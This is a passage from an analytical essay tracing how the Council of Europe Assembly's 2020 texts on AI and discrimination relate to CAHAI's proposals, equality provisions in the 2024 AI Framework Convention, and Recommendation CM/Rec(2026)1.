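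The last change is the one most likely to reflect the Assembly's influence, because Resolution 2343 had called on states to spare victims a disproportionate burden of proof. But CAHAI cited ECRI's guidance on this point, so the idea could easily have come from that guidance. The final text is stronger than the November draft in some places and weaker in others. If the recommendation had an effect, it was not enough to protect the draft's boldest proposal on equality.

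### Was the request too late?

The formal procedure was too slow to affect CAHAI's study, which the Assembly wanted to influence. CAHAI adopted the study eight weeks after the vote, and CDADI commented three weeks after that. CDDH met in mid-June, nearly four weeks after the ministers' decision in Hamburg, and the reply came three months later. Assembly representatives could attend CAHAI's meetings, and CAHAI's drafters had cited Lacroix's report by 11 November. Any effect on the study must have come through such direct contact, since neither steering committee had commented before CAHAI adopted it.

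An earlier reply would probably not have changed the conclusion that a framework was needed. CAHAI had already found gaps in the law, and discrimination was one of its main examples. The ministers had largely accepted the case for a framework by May 2021, and more attention to equality would have strengthened it.

In September 2021 the content of the framework was still undecided. Negotiations had not begun, the Deputies were considering their options, and CAHAI had three months left to propose what a legal instrument should contain. A promise about "future work" could therefore matter more at that stage than one about feasibility. But the ministers had enough information to make a much more specific promise. The study they cited proposed audits and rules on the burden of proof, and CDDH had told them in June about the planned instrument on AI and equality. Their reply mentioned neither these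 proposals nor the planned instrument.

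## Did equality enter the legal instruments that followed?

Both of the main texts that followed address equality. The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, has a short article on it, but the article leaves states to choose their own measures and is not yet in force. Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in March 2026, goes into far more detail about preventing discrimination and helping victims, but is not legally binding.

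### What CAHAI proposed

CAHAI agreed its final proposals at a plenary meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), it recommended a binding transversal treaty with a provision on "equal treatment and non-discrimination". The provision was meant to keep unjustified bias out of AI systems and prevent discriminatory effects from their use. CAHAI also wanted provisions on gender equality and the rights of vulnerable groups, including children, and suggested rules on whether a system's data are representative.

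This was much less than CAHAI had suggested in its feasibility study a year earlier. The final proposals contain nothing on the burden of proof or on equality bodies. They still include independent audits, but mainly for a possible separate instrument on AI in the public sector, where authorities would also list their systems in public registers.

CAHAI worried about duplicating or even fragmenting human rights law, so it wanted a treaty to adapt existing rights only where current standards could not sufficiently protect people from the effects of AI. That rule is sensible, but it does not explain the omissions very well, because CAHAI had already found gaps in non-discrimination law.

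### Equality in the Framework Convention

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty. The EU took part, as did eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

Article 10 has two paragraphs:

- Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life cycle respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing international and domestic law provide.
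- Each party undertakes to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, so as to achieve fair, just and equitable outcomes, in line with its existing human rights obligations.

The second paragraph goes further than CAHAI's proposal. A state could satisfy the first paragraph by acting against a recruitment tool that marks women down. The second also covers the inequality the tool learned from, although how much a state must do about it depends on its existing commitments elsewhere.

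Article 17 requires states to carry out the treaty without discrimination on any ground. A government that set up a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI could not, for example, exclude an ethnic minority from it. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause, so Article 17 is weak evidence of any special concern about AI and discrimination. The preamble is better evidence. In the text reproduced by the legal website datenrecht.ch, the signatories say they are concerned that AI could create or worsen inequalities, including those experienced by women and people in vulnerable situations.

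The words "adopt or maintain" largely determine what Article 10 requires in practice. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says new or existing measures may be sufficient, including court rulings, non-binding guidance and general non-discrimination laws that do not mention AI. It also says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. A state with good equality laws might therefore have to change very little.

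It would still have to assess the risks first. The explanatory report lists welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, policing and targeted advertising among the areas where harm could arise, much the same fields that Lacroix covered. A government that had seriously assessed a system like SyRI before using it might have found the risk of bias that the Dutch judges could not investigate.

Robodebt, one of Lacroix's main examples, would probably fall outside the treaty. The Council of Europe distinguishes AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule.

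### The choice over private companies

The treaty's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. Parties must address the risks from these actors, but they have a great deal of freedom in how they do so.

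CAHAI had recommended that the treaty cover AI systems whether public or private actors developed and used them. The change from this recommendation matters for equality because employers, banks and advertising platforms make many of the decisions that can be discriminatory. For example, Amazon's recruiting tool and Facebook's system for housing advertisements were both private.

The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* take different approaches to private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that already sets rules for companies selling or using AI there. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", which its declaration does not specify.

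The Assembly objected to this arrangement before the treaty was final. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The vote was a necessary step in making the treaty, but the Assembly could only give an opinion, not amend the text. In the committee report behind that opinion, the Assembly recalled its 2020 texts on AI, including Resolution 2343.

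Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, was more concerned about enforcement. Its *Safeguarding equality in Europe* describes a joint statement with the network of national human rights institutions, in which the two networks said the draft lacked sufficient safeguards to make AI systems comply with human rights. They wanted stronger oversight nationally and at the Council of Europe. Equality bodies would probably gain from stronger oversight, but they also know how hard discrimination is to prove. The final treaty requires each party to have at least one independent oversight mechanism, but this need not be an equality body.

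There is a good case for the flexibility, because countries have different legal systems and a rule that suits a police force may not suit a small employer. CAHAI also wanted states outside Europe to join, because AI companies work across borders. It pointed to the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and data protection, which then had 66 and 55 parties, many of them non-member states.

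This supports Lacroix's argument that algorithms "know no borders". A strict treaty that the United States refused to join would have had less effect on American companies at home, but a flexible one may not have much effect on them either if the American government chooses voluntary measures. The Council of Europe says the drafters expect parties to develop their approach over time if they do not apply the treaty's rules to companies, but the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

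### Signed but not in force

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states (including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine) and five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified by the end of October, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

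None of the EU's 27 member states appears separately on the list. The EU has declared that the treaty will apply throughout its territory, within the limits of its powers. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed.

The flexibility may have helped attract signatures from other continents, but it has not yet led to many ratifications. People who suffer discrimination by an algorithm still depend on the older law that the Assembly cited in 2020 and on newer national and EU rules.

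### A separate recommendation on equality

The treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and one on equality was already in preparation. In June 2021, CDDH had mentioned CDADI's plan for it, but the instrument took nearly five more years.

The first step was a study by Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist, and Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of European law, which proposed a specific instrument. CDADI adopted the study in 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*. A new expert committee then met four times between February 2024 and October 2025 to work on drafts by the organisation's secretariat. Its members included Bartoletti, Xenidis and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had written the earlier study for ECRI. At the first meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 1st meeting* (2024), the experts agreed to review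 the 2023 study's key terms and to keep their text consistent with the draft treaty. A Google manager also told them about the company's work on discrimination.

The experts discussed discrimination by proxy, which CAHAI had thought might not fit existing legal categories. They agreed that it could be direct or indirect and chose broad language to cover both, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 3rd meeting* (2025). In the final text, discrimination can occur through apparently neutral information that correlates with a protected characteristic. This would include a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, but it would include the feasibility study's online shop example only if the choice of browser also correlated with a protected characteristic such as age or sex.

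EU governments set a condition for their support on 13 November 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2025/2350* (2025), the Polish version of their decision, allows support only if no changes recommend measures that conflict with or go beyond the duties of AI providers (who supply AI systems) and deployers (who use them) under the AI Act. The EU has no seat on the Committee of Ministers, so its member states were to present this position jointly. They hold 27 of the 46 seats, enough to block a two-thirds majority.

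The condition applied to changes from the October draft, which EU governments were otherwise ready to support. It made late improvements for victims difficult if they imposed new duties on companies. The condition is reasonable in that companies would struggle to follow two conflicting sets of European rules. However, the AI Act mainly regulates the safety of products on the market, while the recommendation is about equality. The ministers noted in the recommendation's preamble that a system can comply with AI regulation and still discriminate.

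The Deputies adopted the recommendation on 4 March 2026 and took note of an explanatory memorandum, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026). The recommendation covers both public and private actors, whereas the treaty gives states a choice about companies. Its list of protected characteristics includes race, religion and age, none of which appeared in CAHAI's mandate.

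The text overlaps a great deal with what the Assembly had asked for in Resolution 2343:

| Subject | Resolution 2343 (2020) | CM/Rec(2026)1 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Spare victims a disproportionate burden | Apply existing rules on evidence or consider new ones, including a shift of the burden |
| Equality bodies | Strengthen them | Provide resources and independence; where appropriate, let them bring court cases |
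| Public registers | Require one for public authorities' use of AI | Contribute to, maintain or consider creating registers of AI systems that significantly affect human rights |
| Parliamentary debate | Debate public authorities' use of AI | Hold regular debates, where appropriate |
| Notice to parliament before deployment | Require governments to give it | No counterpart |
| Impact assessment | Companies and public bodies invited to test systems before use | Providers and deployers should assess risks to equality before deployment and repeatedly afterwards |
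| Workforce diversity | Bring more women and minorities into technical education | Encourage and support employers to diversify staff at all levels, including AI designers |

The ministers' text, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), is stronger on impact assessments, which states should "introduce or maintain", not merely invite. It is also more precise about when shifting the burden of proof could be justified: when a company or authority allegedly took no steps against bias, or failed to disclose information it was obliged to disclose. Such a shift would help in secretive cases like SyRI, as would the advice that states consider letting equality bodies obtain information about AI systems and test them.

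The Assembly wanted parliaments to require registers of public authorities' AI systems in general. The ministers advised states only to consider a register, so a state can follow that advice and still decide against one. The ministers' register would be limited to systems with a significant impact on human rights, but it could include private-sector systems.

Another weak point is that states need not apply the recommendation to activities that directly concern their national security interests, although their existing human rights obligations still apply. The experts added this exception in October 2025 at Germany's request, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025). The treaty has a similar exception. Because the recommendation is not binding, the exception has little legal effect, but it gives governments an easy reason not to examine systems used in areas,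 such as border surveillance, that they can present as matters of national security.

The ministers asked governments to regularly review how they are carrying out the recommendation and to report back. CDADI plans to help by compiling promising national practices before its mandate ends in 2027.

### How much came from the Assembly?

The Council of Europe lists Recommendation 2183 and Resolution 2343 in the treaty's explanatory report among the texts that negotiators "took into account", which is close to the wording of the Assembly's own request. But the two texts appear in a footnote with 11 others from the same week in 2020, some on subjects as distant as autonomous vehicles, and the main list also includes work by the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. The footnote is good evidence that the drafters knew of the recommendation, but it does little to show that the recommendation changed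 Article 10, especially as CAHAI had put discrimination first among its concerns before the Assembly voted.

The best evidence that CM/Rec(2026)1 drew on the Assembly's work is a single phrase. In its news item about Lacroix's draft resolution, PACE wrote that public authorities' use of AI should be "subject to adequate parliamentary oversight and public scrutiny". The ministers used the same eight words about public authorities in 2026, and followed them with a reference to parliamentary debates, which the Assembly had also wanted. The wording probably came from the Assembly, either directly or through another document that had borrowed it.

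The Assembly had opportunities to raise its texts on AI and discrimination with the experts. Mireille Clapot, a French member of its equality committee, attended their first meeting, and the committee's secretary, Carolina Lasén Diaz, attended the first, second and fourth. But the published summaries of the four meetings do not mention Resolution 2343 or Recommendation 2183. At the fourth, the Assembly's representatives reported on a newer resolution on AI and migration and a planned report on AI and gender equality.

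Most of the other similarities have at least one equally good explanation:

- **Equality bodies:** the experts revised this chapter to bring it closer to EU directives on standards for such bodies.
- **Public registers:** CAHAI had suggested in 2021 that these include the results of impact assessments. The ministers' version can include summaries of them, so it resembles CAHAI's proposal more than the Assembly's.
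- **Burden of proof:** CAHAI had already taken this up in its feasibility study, citing ECRI.
- **Bias in general:** the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights presented its own report on biased algorithms to the experts, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 2nd meeting* (2024).

The preamble to CM/Rec(2026)1 does not name any Assembly text, but this is only weak evidence against the Assembly's influence, because the preamble names only treaties and refers to existing standards and recommendations in general terms. The experts intended the explanatory memorandum to give the sources behind their advice. A reference to the Assembly there would strengthen the case for influence but, like the treaty's footnote, might show only that the drafters knew of the Assembly's work.

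The Assembly's more unusual demands are a better test of its influence, because fewer other bodies were making them. The ministers' text includes parliamentary oversight and debates, in wording that suggests they came from the Assembly. But it omits the duty to notify parliament before deploying a system, which would have given members a chance to object in time. Both demands came from Resolution 2343, not Recommendation 2183, so even the clearest sign of influence comes from a text that the Committee of Ministers did not have to answer.
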